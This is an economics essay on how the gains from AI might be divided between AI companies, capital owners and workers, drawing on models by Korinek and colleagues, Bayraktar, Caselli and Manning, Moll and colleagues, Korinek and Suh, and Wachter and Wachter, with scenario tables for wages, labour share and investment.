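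Narayanan and Kapur think that selling access to AI models is even more exposed to price competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models of similar quality at similar cost, public tests make them easy to compare, and software can route each request to the cheapest. Some railway customers had no other line nearby, but an AI company can serve almost anyone from a distant data centre. Cheaper models with freely available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) also make it harder for the leaders to keep prices high. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue growth came partly from what Dina, relaying Bloomberg, describes as aggressive price cuts.

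Higher sales might not make up for thin margins. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a 5 percent margin, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of today's world economy.

The historical reason infrastructure builders kept so little of the gains is less clear. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, argues that regulation, more than competition, stopped railway, electricity and telecoms companies from collecting more. If he is right, the same outcome for AI would depend on governments acting. Narayanan and Kapur also rely partly on economic theory, but the Bertrand argument has a gap. If prices fall to the cost of running a model, nobody recovers the cost of training it. Some companies would then run out of money and leave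 the market, and the survivors could raise their prices.

### How AI companies could keep more

Large AI companies have an advantage because training a model is very expensive, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. A company with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales and spend more on its next model. In chip manufacturing, a similar advantage has helped TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, come close to a monopoly at the leading edge and earn lasting profits despite enormous investment.

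Lock-in is another way to keep prices up, and Narayanan and Kapur expect it to be the most important one. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades, largely because their customers find it hard to leave. An AI system that has handled an insurer's claims for years would hold the insurer's documents, procedures and past decisions, and the insurer's staff might have forgotten how to do the work themselves. If changing suppliers would cost the insurer the equivalent of $30,000 a year, its supplier could charge almost $50,000 a year while equally good rivals offered the same work for $20,000.

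They think "digital workers" could create the strongest lock-in by learning things about a company that nobody had written down. Digital workers would also compete for the money employers now spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. But large customers know about lock-in from earlier software and may insist on the right to take their data elsewhere. Established software companies such as Salesforce and SAP already hold much of that data, and Microsoft and Google can add AI to products customers already pay for, so the profits from lock-in might not go to the AI laboratories.

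An AI company could also keep more of the gains if its model were much better than anyone else's. Narayanan and Kapur find it highly implausible that AI systems will improve themselves so fast that one laboratory leaves the rest behind. But in Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, using AI to build better AI is the core of the company's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If all the leading laboratories succeeded at about the same time, faster progress wouldn't give any of them much power over prices.

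Even without any of this, a shortage of computing power could keep the laboratories' margins high for a while. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to support them, but Narayanan and Kapur think new data centres and more efficient software will end the shortage. The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to hardware suppliers and to companies that help businesses use AI, leaving little for the laboratories in between. So far, Nvidia's results fit this forecast better than Anthropic's rising margins do.

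### What share prices can tell us

Share prices are a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money if they expect too much. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, Smith (August 2025) argued that markets did not expect AI companies to take most of the economy's income. The share prices of large listed AI companies were somewhat high relative to their earnings, but not astronomical, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together worth less than $1 trillion. Smith attributed this to investors expecting competition to limit profits.

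Valuations have since changed a great deal. Anthropic alone was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares ended the day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which would value the company at about $1.75 trillion.

At the 6.5 percent net return that Korinek and colleagues use, a steady profit of about $114 billion a year would justify even that price. That profit is less than 1 percent of American wages and salaries, so the price doesn't imply that Anthropic will collect most of what workers now earn. Smith's broader point therefore still holds despite the rise in valuations.

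His explanation is harder to test. A modest share price could mean investors expect strong competition, but it could also mean they doubt AI will replace many workers, or fear that governments will tax the profits heavily. Very fast growth would probably also raise interest rates, which would lower what investors will pay today for future profits.

Investors can also be badly wrong. Between 1995 and 2000, the value of American computer, software and telecoms companies rose by about $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this increase would make sense if the companies could keep 90 percent of the benefit from their innovations. If they kept only the share that innovators had historically kept, the increase should have been about $400 billion.

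## How would the gains be split in an intermediate takeoff?

In an intermediate takeoff, production still needs people for some work, so workers and capital owners share what AI adds to output. Korinek and colleagues built the most detailed recent model of this split. In their results, owners receive most of the gain by 2030, because AI requires a lot of new capital, which takes time to build. Total pay hardly changes, but workers whose jobs AI can do lose income while other workers gain.

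The Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. The model compares three scenarios for the United States with a baseline without AI, in which output grows 2 percent a year. The scenarios aren't forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign them probabilities.

### Automating a task or assisting with it

The model tracks each performance of a task separately, so a law firm might use AI for one contract review and not for the next. AI can automate the review, which means capital does it alone, or it can assist a lawyer, who then works faster. The cost of the review falls by the same proportion in both cases, and the effect on productivity is the same. But after automation, the firm keeps the savings and the rest of what it used to pay the lawyer for that review goes to the owners of computers and software, whereas with assistance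 someone still earns a wage for the work.

When contract reviews become 10 percent cheaper relative to other tasks, firms buy only about 5 percent more of them, because the elasticity across tasks is 0.5. Total spending on reviews therefore falls.

When AI raises the gross return on capital, meaning the return before wear and obsolescence, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in that return. A rise from 11.5 to 12.5 percent is an 8.7 percent increase, so it would lead to about 26 percent more capital.

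Korinek and colleagues chose the value of 3 themselves. They halved a long-run estimate from earlier research because savers and builders need time, but 3 is still more than five years of ordinary saving would produce. They chose a relatively high value because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. The results depend heavily on this number, and if capital were much harder to add, average pay could fall.

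### Dividing a 3 percent productivity gain

With competitive markets, all income from production goes to workers or to capital owners. If the economy produces more from the same amount of work and capital, the extra must show up as higher pay per worker or a higher return per unit of capital. For small changes, this gives an accounting rule:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the gross return on capital ≈ rise in productivity

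The weights are the labour share and capital share before AI. The rule holds regardless of how much of the AI use is automation and how easily one task replaces another.

In the "substantial change" scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work that people do, measured by pay. Firms actually use it for 40 percent of that work. The saving is 0.45 in natural logarithms, which means that the cost of each task performed with AI falls by 36 percent. Since labour receives 60 percent of income, the productivity gain is

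0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percent.

If capital were freely available at the old return, the second term in the accounting rule would be zero and the whole gain would go to wages. They would rise by 0.032 ÷ 0.6, or about 5.5 percent, which is more than the productivity gain because wages are only 60 percent of income.

But capital isn't freely available in the model. Firms compete for computing equipment and push the gross return 4.6 percent above its old level. The higher return takes up 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 of the gain, more than half. This leaves 0.0144 for wages, and dividing by 0.6 gives a wage rise of about 2.4 percent.

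The exact solution is 1.9 percent. The simple formula gives a different result partly because it overstates the productivity gain. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, firms spend a smaller share of their budgets on them, so further savings on those tasks matter less. The full model, which also includes unemployment and faster research, puts the average wage 2.1 percent above the path without AI.

### Why a mediocre AI can be worse for workers

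The total gain to wages and capital depends on how much cheaper machines are than the workers they replace. If AI takes over many tasks and saves little on each, firms need a lot of new capital but have little extra output to pay for it, so the return on capital rises at the expense of wages. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation that saves this little "so-so automation".

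The substantial scenario assumes that AI cuts the cost of each task by 36 percent. If it cut the cost by less than about 22 percent and everything else stayed the same, the first-order equations from Korinek and colleagues imply that the average wage would end up below its path without AI. So at a given level of automation, better AI raises the average wage in this model.

In the substantial scenario, three effects change the labour share, which starts at 60 percent:

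- Automation moves work to capital, even after AI creates some new tasks for people. This lowers the labour share by about 4 points.
- The remaining human tasks become expensive relative to the automated ones, and firms can't easily do without them. This adds back a little over 1 point.
- Capital itself becomes more expensive, so firms spend more of their money on it. This takes away another 0.9 points.

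Together they lower the labour share by about 3.7 percentage points. The full model gives a fall of 3.9 points, which is almost as much as the American labour share fell in the four decades after 1980, according to the estimate that Korinek and colleagues cite.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how often it replaces a worker.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
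|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work actually done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

These assumptions lead to the following results. All percentages with a plus sign are relative to the path without AI.

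| Result in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Output rises by much more than productivity because the economy also has more capital. In the substantial scenario, productivity contributes about 3 points of the 8.3 percent rise in output, and most of the rest comes from a capital stock that is 13.8 percent larger.

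Labour income is higher in the substantial scenario than in the extreme one, although the economy is much smaller in the substantial scenario. In the "extreme change" scenario, people with jobs earn 9.7 percent more on average, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs, so total labour income barely changes. If the economy would have produced 100 units without AI, it produces about 132 in this scenario. Workers still receive about 60 units, and owners receive about 72.5 instead of 40.

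Someone who owned capital before the boom and kept the same amount would earn about 28 percent more, because the net return is higher. The 81.4 percent rise in owners' total income is larger partly because the capital stock grows by 56.3 percent, and somebody had to pay for the additional data centres and equipment. Owners also spend part of their 72.5 units replacing equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. After that expense, their income roughly doubles, from 23 units to 45.

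These numbers depend heavily on the assumption about new human tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and appeared at about half its pace over the following three decades. In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people. If it instead created one for every two it automated, with the other assumptions unchanged and unemployment ignored, the labour share would be about 55 percent in the model's equations. An AI that can do half of human work might also learn the new tasks, so it is uncertain whether many would be left for people.

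Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults about what they expect from AI, and ran the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered all the necessary questions. The median labour share for 2030 was 57.2 percent, between the modest and substantial scenarios. But opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents thought that AI would save no time, even on work that suits it.

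### Office workers lose, electricians gain

About 62 percent of American workers have jobs classified as cognitive in the model, which are those in management, the professions, sales and offices. The rest, including cooks, drivers and electricians, form a second group whose work AI doesn't directly affect.

| Result in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
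| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment, since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Electricians gain because people in a richer economy buy more of everything, including wiring, and AI hasn't made wiring any cheaper. Demand for work like theirs, in data centres and elsewhere, grows in proportion to output and shrinks only slowly as their pay rises. Meanwhile, AI reduces the number of people needed to write reports or process orders. Some of the people no longer needed for that work would have to become electricians, which takes time.

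In the extreme scenario, the total pay of cognitive workers is 31 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while the total pay of all other workers is higher by nearly the same dollar amount. Total labour income therefore changes little, even though a very large amount of it shifts from cognitive workers to other workers.

Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower pay or through unemployment depends on how quickly their wages adjust. In the main results, half of the gap between their actual wage and the wage at which all of them would have work closes each year. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent below the path without AI, and unemployment among these workers would be 2.6 percent. If wages barely adjusted, their pay would be 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

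The economy as a whole would gain almost three times what cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9 percent of output would restore their income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. Such a transfer would be roughly as large as Social Security and Medicare combined, the American programmes for pensions and older people's health care. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

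The line between the two groups is crude. Nurses and teachers count as cognitive workers, although much of their work is physical or must be done in person. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a laid-off manager who becomes a builder immediately earns as much as other builders. In reality, people who lose a job and change occupation often take a large pay cut, so the model probably understates some workers' losses.

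### What the model leaves out

The lack of robotics matters most for the workers who gain, because their higher pay depends on machines being unable to do their jobs. Capable robots could reverse much of the 33.6 percent wage increase, and full automation would leave no jobs that machines can't do. Korinek and colleagues stop their analysis at 2030 largely for this reason.

The model also has no economic profit. If a few AI companies or chipmakers could keep their prices well above cost, as Nvidia does now, owners would receive more than the model shows, and workers and customers would receive less.

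The model doesn't include decisions about saving either. The supply of capital follows a fixed formula that doesn't distinguish computer chips from warehouses. In many other economic models, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand a higher return. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this effect could raise the return on capital substantially, and they plan to add it in a later version.

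The model also leaves out further improvements in the many tasks that machines already did before 2024, which probably makes its results too pessimistic for workers. Because tasks are complements, cheaper machine work in those tasks would make human work relatively more valuable and support the labour share.

The model also doesn't cover who owns the capital, so we can't use it to calculate how much any household gains or loses once capital income is included.

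### Households with few assets

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy where households vary in both skill and wealth. People save by owning capital but can't insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. Economists call such markets incomplete. The paper compares the economy without automation to the one it eventually settles into with automation, and leaves out the years in between.

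In Bayraktar's optimistic case, automation makes production much more efficient and complements highly skilled workers. Output rises by 44 percent, the capital stock by 63 percent, and total household consumption by 18 percent.

Yet average consumption among low-skilled households with little wealth falls by 17 percent, from 0.844 to 0.702, because their pay falls by about a quarter and they have little capital income to make up for it. High-skilled households with equally little wealth consume 7 percent more. An economy can thus become much richer while the people who depend entirely on pay for automated work become poorer, even in the long run.

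In the pessimistic case, automation takes more low-skilled work, makes old equipment obsolete sooner and leaves more people stuck in low-skilled jobs. Total consumption falls by about half. Much of that fall comes from the assumption about skills. With the same amount of automation, consumption is 0.609 if automation pushes people towards low-skilled work, 0.889 if it has no such effect, and 1.162 if it helps them move up. Bayraktar has no data to show which assumption is right, and presents both cases as scenarios.

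In the pessimistic case, raising the share of automation profits that goes to domestic households from zero to 60 percent increases total consumption by only about 1.5 percent. The profits are small in that case, and households receive them in proportion to their existing wealth, so poor households get very little.

Bayraktar also estimates which of the two cases fits the current American economy, and finds it slightly on the pessimistic side of the boundary. This is weak evidence, because the result depends on an assumed loss of 2.5 cents in exposed workers' pay for each dollar that AI adds to capital income. A loss of 2.1 cents would have put the economy on the other side.

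The two models also disagree about which workers are in danger. For Korinek and colleagues, it is office workers and professionals, while in Bayraktar it is the low-skilled. Both start from evidence that people in better-paid jobs are more exposed to AI, but they differ on whether AI mainly replaces these people or makes them more productive. In the data that Korinek and colleagues draw on, about half of the use of Anthropic's chatbot in late 2025 looked like automation, as did about three quarters of the use through its interface for software developers. This suggests that replacement becomes more common as companies build AI into their own systems, though a company can hand a task to AI without eliminating a job.

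### What the labour share shows so far

Most of the fall in the measured American labour share came long before AI could have caused it. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Axios) and 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr says the fall began in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

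By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The same release's indices of labour costs and prices for the business sector imply that the share was about 54.6 percent in 2024 and 54 percent at the end of 2025. So it fell by about 1.8 points, and roughly two thirds of that fall came in the first half of 2026.

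Those six months don't look much like a wave of automation. Productivity in the business sector grew at annual rates of only 0.6 and then 1.2 percent. But prices rose at annual rates of 4.7 and then 7.4 percent, while the labour cost of each unit of output rose by just over 1 percent. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations were 17.8 percent higher than a year earlier.

The third quarter fits an AI explanation somewhat better. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and unit labour costs fell by 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Unless prices also fell, workers' share must have declined again. The Commerce Department's separate measure put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income, according to Main Street Independent. Productivity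 figures for a single quarter are volatile, but Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) saw a longer trend of businesses producing more with about the same hours of work. It listed early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with greater efficiency and better use of existing staff.

The model of Korinek and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much AI could have lowered the labour share so far. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of human work and that firms used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. With those figures, their equations imply that AI has lowered the labour share by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points since 2024, depending on how often it replaces workers. That would be between a tenth and a little under half of the measured fall since 2024, and less than a tenth of the fall since 2000.

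An effect of that size would be hard to see in the data. The official figure for the first quarter of 2026 has changed by 0.4 points, from 54.1 percent in Bayraktar to 53.7 percent in Crosby. The range also comes from a model with assumed settings, so it shows only what AI could plausibly have done.

The AI boom could also have lowered the labour share without replacing any workers. Nvidia's operating profit in its October quarter was equivalent to $310 billion a year, or about 1 percent of American national income, although not all of it counts as American income. High chip prices produce profits like these and so raise the owners' share, an effect that the competitive model excludes.

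A small effect in 2026 doesn't rule out a large one by 2030. The three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI's reach and use in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. We would therefore expect to see small effects at this point in both the modest and the extreme scenario.

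## How long would the high returns last?

The owners of AI and its inputs could earn unusually high returns until competition, new capital or full automation ends them. Nobody has a firm estimate of how long this period, the profit window, would last. A lead in model quality seems to last months, while a shortage of chips and data centres could last years. A small part of the higher return might be permanent.

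### How quickly rivals catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading laboratories can charge. Using an index that combines many tests of ability, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares about 110 results on 17 tests and puts open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, so the private results are probably closer to the gap a customer would notice.

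Rivals have sometimes taken longer to catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that open models matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and GPT-4o in December 2024, after about seven months.

A short lead makes it hard to recover the cost of a model. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion developing one, and can charge well above its computing costs only until an equally good open model appears. To break even, it has to earn $500 million a month on top of those costs if its lead lasts four months, or about $220 million a month if it lasts nine.

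Prices for a given AI ability are also falling quickly. AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Narayanan and Kapur expect the rapid fall in token prices to continue. They don't think this necessarily hurts the laboratories, because customers may buy so many more tokens that total revenue rises. A laboratory keeps the same percentage margin if it halves its price because its costs have halved, but its margin shrinks if it halves its price only because a rival has caught up.

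The leading laboratories keep releasing better models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models become able to do even more valuable tasks. A laboratory can therefore lose its pricing power over each model within months and still earn high margins for years, as long as it stays ahead. Anthropic's revenue was about twice its computing costs in the second quarter of 2026, when open models were only months behind.

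Staying ahead is expensive, though. Narayanan and Kapur describe an "upgrade treadmill", on which laboratories spend more than their revenue on training the next model. Shareholders might then receive little of that revenue while the lead lasts. Once progress slows, the laboratories can spend less on training, but their rivals also have time to catch up.

### Building until the shortage ends

New factories and data centres, rather than rival AI models, end a shortage of chips. Korinek and Suh (2024) model how this happens in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can perform every task people can). They suppose that AI suddenly becomes able to do a set of tasks, but that almost no computing equipment exists to run it.

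At first, people still do nearly all of this work, so a unit of computing equipment earns as much as the labour it replaces. Investors put all their new money into computing. As the equipment spreads, displaced workers look for other jobs and wages fall. Once machines have taken over the whole set of tasks, more equipment no longer displaces anyone. The return on computing then drops sharply until it equals the return on other capital, while wages recover. Korinek and Suh give no dates for these steps and say the adjustment may take a long time.

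Companies are building AI capital fast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The last column below is a rough calculation based on the paper's assumptions that these companies had $620 billion of AI capital before the boom and that this capital loses a quarter of its value each year.

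| Year | Spending | Compared with US GDP | AI capital at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | $690 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | $900 billion |
| 2026 (forecast in June) | $755 billion | 2.4% | $1,430 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | $2,160 billion |

On these figures, AI capital would grow about 3.5-fold in four years. The telecoms boom peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. But the shortage ends only if capacity grows faster than demand for AI, which has also been growing very quickly.

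### Why workers could gain afterwards

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, show that when the return on capital goes back to normal, the gains from the technology go to workers on average. This holds as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Historically, investment goods have become relatively cheaper.

The earlier version of the paper, Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), sets out the assumptions:

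- Doubling all inputs doubles output.
- The interest rate stays the same.
- Markets are perfectly competitive.
- Rich and poor people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions.

The argument is easiest to follow with one good and one kind of worker. Leaving out materials, total wages are whatever remains of output after capital has its share:

wL = F − (r + δ)K

Here w is the wage, L the number of workers, F output, r the interest rate, δ the rate at which capital wears out, and K the amount of capital. Better technology raises F. Firms may also buy more machines, but they stop when the last machine adds just enough output to cover its cost, so the extra machines don't reduce what workers earn. If r doesn't change, the whole gain from better technology goes to wages.

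As in the model of Korinek and colleagues, a higher r shifts some of that gain from workers to owners of capital. In the economy with 100 units of output and 350 units of capital, a rise of one percentage point in r gives owners an extra 3.5 units a year. If a technology directly added 3 units of output while r rose by that much, workers would receive half a unit less than before.

Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the central result to the economist Herbert Simon. Simon thought technology could lower real wages only by making capital so scarce that interest rates rose sharply. A long shortage of AI equipment could make capital that scarce.

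Even under Caselli and Manning's assumptions, some groups of workers can lose. At least one group must gain, and everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations. The labour share can still fall, because firms may use much more capital. Workers could also lose if AI reduced competition, or if robots required a scarce mineral whose owners could charge more for it.

Caselli and Manning compare only long-run outcomes, so we can't use their result to estimate how many years workers would wait. They also warn that their method doesn't suit an economy where robots are as capable as people.

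### When equipment ages before it pays

AI equipment has to earn back its cost quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that it loses 25 percent of its value a year, compared with 7 percent for other capital, and that investors want a return of 15 percent. Equipment that costs $100 therefore has to earn $40 in its first year.

If the equipment's income falls by a quarter each year, the owner collects about $109 in the first four years and continues to earn some income after that. If better chips arrive sooner than expected and the income falls by 40 percent a year instead, the equipment would earn only $100 over its whole life. The owner would recover the $100 it cost but earn no return.

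Owners of data centres can thus lose money while demand for AI is growing, even as the chipmaker that sells the replacements may make large profits. A shortage of the newest chips gives the owners some protection, because customers who can't get them will keep renting old ones.

Because the equipment ages fast, a glut also wouldn't last as long as it did for railways or optical fibre. If companies stopped buying equipment, half of the effective capacity would be gone in about two and a half years, though the buildings and power connections would last longer. Returns could therefore recover fairly soon after a crash, though perhaps for different owners.

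### Why part of the gain might stay with capital

Caselli and Manning assume that the interest rate stays the same, and see no clear reason why technology would raise it permanently. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) offer a reason why it would in *Uneven Growth*.

Many standard models treat all households as one family that lives forever. Whenever the return on capital is above a fixed rate, which depends on how patient the family is, it saves more. Capital grows until the return is back at that rate. In the model of Moll and colleagues, by contrast, people sometimes lose or spend their entire fortunes, perhaps because a business fails or a parent leaves nothing to the children. Others have to build up new wealth out of their wages, and they need a higher return to do it fast enough. The more an economy depends on capital, the higher that return has to be:

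r = ρ + pσα

In this equation, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, σ measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises α, so it permanently raises the return r. If nobody ever lost a fortune, p would be zero and technology would have no lasting effect on the return.

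Moll and colleagues apply the model to American automation between 1980 and 2014, which they assume raised productivity by 2.5 percent and capital's share of income from 34.5 to 43 percent. In the model, the return on wealth rises permanently from 6.5 to 7.2 percent and output rises by 11 percent, but the average wage ends up about 1 percent lower.

It is not certain whether wages would rise or fall. Under the accounting rule for dividing a productivity gain between wages and the gross return, a 0.7 percentage point increase in the gross return would absorb roughly 2.1 of the 2.5 percent gain, leaving wages slightly higher. In either case, workers on average would get very little of the gain.

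There is some evidence for a lasting rise in returns. Moll and colleagues estimate that investors' return on their wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on government bonds fell. But other economists have attributed the growing gap between the two to greater market power or to investors paying more for safety, so automation may be only part of the cause.

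A permanent increase of 0.7 points would give owners in the 100-unit economy about 2.5 more units a year. This income would go to the owners of all kinds of productive capital, unlike the profits of a leading AI company.

### How much depends on the supply of capital

Korinek and colleagues based their supply of capital on this work. The long-run estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 6, and they halved that estimate for their main results. They also ran their substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030 with other values.

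| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (main results) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial change** | | | | |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Net return on capital | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Labour share | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| **Extreme change** | | | | |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
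| Net return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

Reading from left to right gives a rough idea of what happens as builders get more time, if AI stops improving. In the extreme scenario, the average wage goes from 9 percent below its path without AI to 30 percent above it. In the substantial scenario, the paper's approximate formula implies that wages gain only if the elasticity is above about 1.3.

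When high returns end, the labour share recovers much less than wages do. With an unlimited supply of capital, owners earn only the ordinary 6.5 percent return, but the labour share in the extreme scenario is still 49 percent, below its old level of 60 percent. Owners receive more in total because they own 82 percent more capital.

At the other end of the range, Korinek and colleagues combine an elasticity of 1 with the AI abilities of the substantial scenario, but assume that AI replaces workers more often, creates no new tasks for them and leaves them out of work for longer. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would then be difficult, because it would take 84 percent of the output that AI adds.

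### How full automation changes the outcome

All of this assumes that labor remains scarce. In Korinek and Suh's main model, it can stop being scarce before machines can do every task.

The model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and machines become able to do harder tasks every year. Korinek and Suh measure capital so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. Labour stays scarce only if

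capital per worker > automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share of tasks

When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, wages stay above the cost of a machine only if the economy has more than 4 units of capital per worker. That threshold rises to 9 units at 90 percent and 99 units at 99 percent. Below the threshold, there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, so some people have to do jobs that machines can also do, and nobody will pay them more than a machine costs. Since all workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's wage falls to that level.

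Automation and the growth of capital are therefore in a race. With the paper's settings, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in a nearly automated economy. What happens to wages in the long run depends on how quickly the share of tasks that need people shrinks:

- If it shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
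- Above 18 percent, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

The exact thresholds depend on assumed values for productivity and saving, so they aren't forecasts. Korinek and Suh also simulate four paths.

| Path | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Grow about as fast as output, 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
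| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last path, some tasks remain too difficult for machines, or society doesn't let machines do them. Capital eventually catches up with automation, and labour becomes scarce again. As Korinek notes, wages can therefore fall even if full automation never happens. The long-run outcome depends most on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save.

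Full automation ends the profit window differently from ordinary construction. Once there is enough of every kind of equipment, AI hardware earns no more than other productive capital, but workers don't receive what its owners lose. In the basic model, the general return on capital stays high because machines can do all the work that additional capital requires.

The model's results change if production also needs a fixed input, such as a mineral that receives 10 percent of income. Capital then can't keep growing. Even with business-as-usual automation, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The return on machines also eventually falls to its ordinary level.

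Automated research has the opposite effect on wages. If it makes machines and workers ever more productive, pay can start growing again after the collapse. People may also prefer human judges, priests or lawmakers, and enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce. A government could slow automation to protect wages, but in the simulation the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of the output it could have had.

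### What the investment boom assumes

Wachter and Wachter use the companies' spending to work out how much more productive AI would have to become to justify it. The five companies' spending from 2024 through 2027 comes to about $2,452 billion, compared with $620 billion of AI capital at the start. After paying for replacements, this is enough to multiply the capital by about 2.7. If the companies expect to earn exactly the return they require, the productivity of the AI sector must have risen by the same factor. (The earlier table shows faster growth because Wachter and Wachter treat the new equipment as if the companies had installed it all in the first year, so more of the money goes on replacements.)

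They then suppose that AI has a 50 percent chance of another boom of this size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Output added by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose a 50 percent chance because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and later lowered it to about 4 percent a year to fit share prices. The two years of high odds are therefore not an estimate of how long economic profits would last. The paper's main calculation can't show this either, because it assumes those profits are zero.

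It does suggest that suppliers are exposed to a fall in investment. Without another boom, yearly investment would settle about 60 percent below its estimated 2027 level, even though companies had been right to build during the first one. Once customers have the capacity they want, they buy only replacements. Nvidia's high profits could therefore end even if AI remained just as useful.

The spending could also be a mistake. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with the spending. Managers may have overestimated the technology, or each company may be building for a market share that not all of them can win. To justify the spending, productivity would have to rise by a factor ranging from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, which started with much less equipment.

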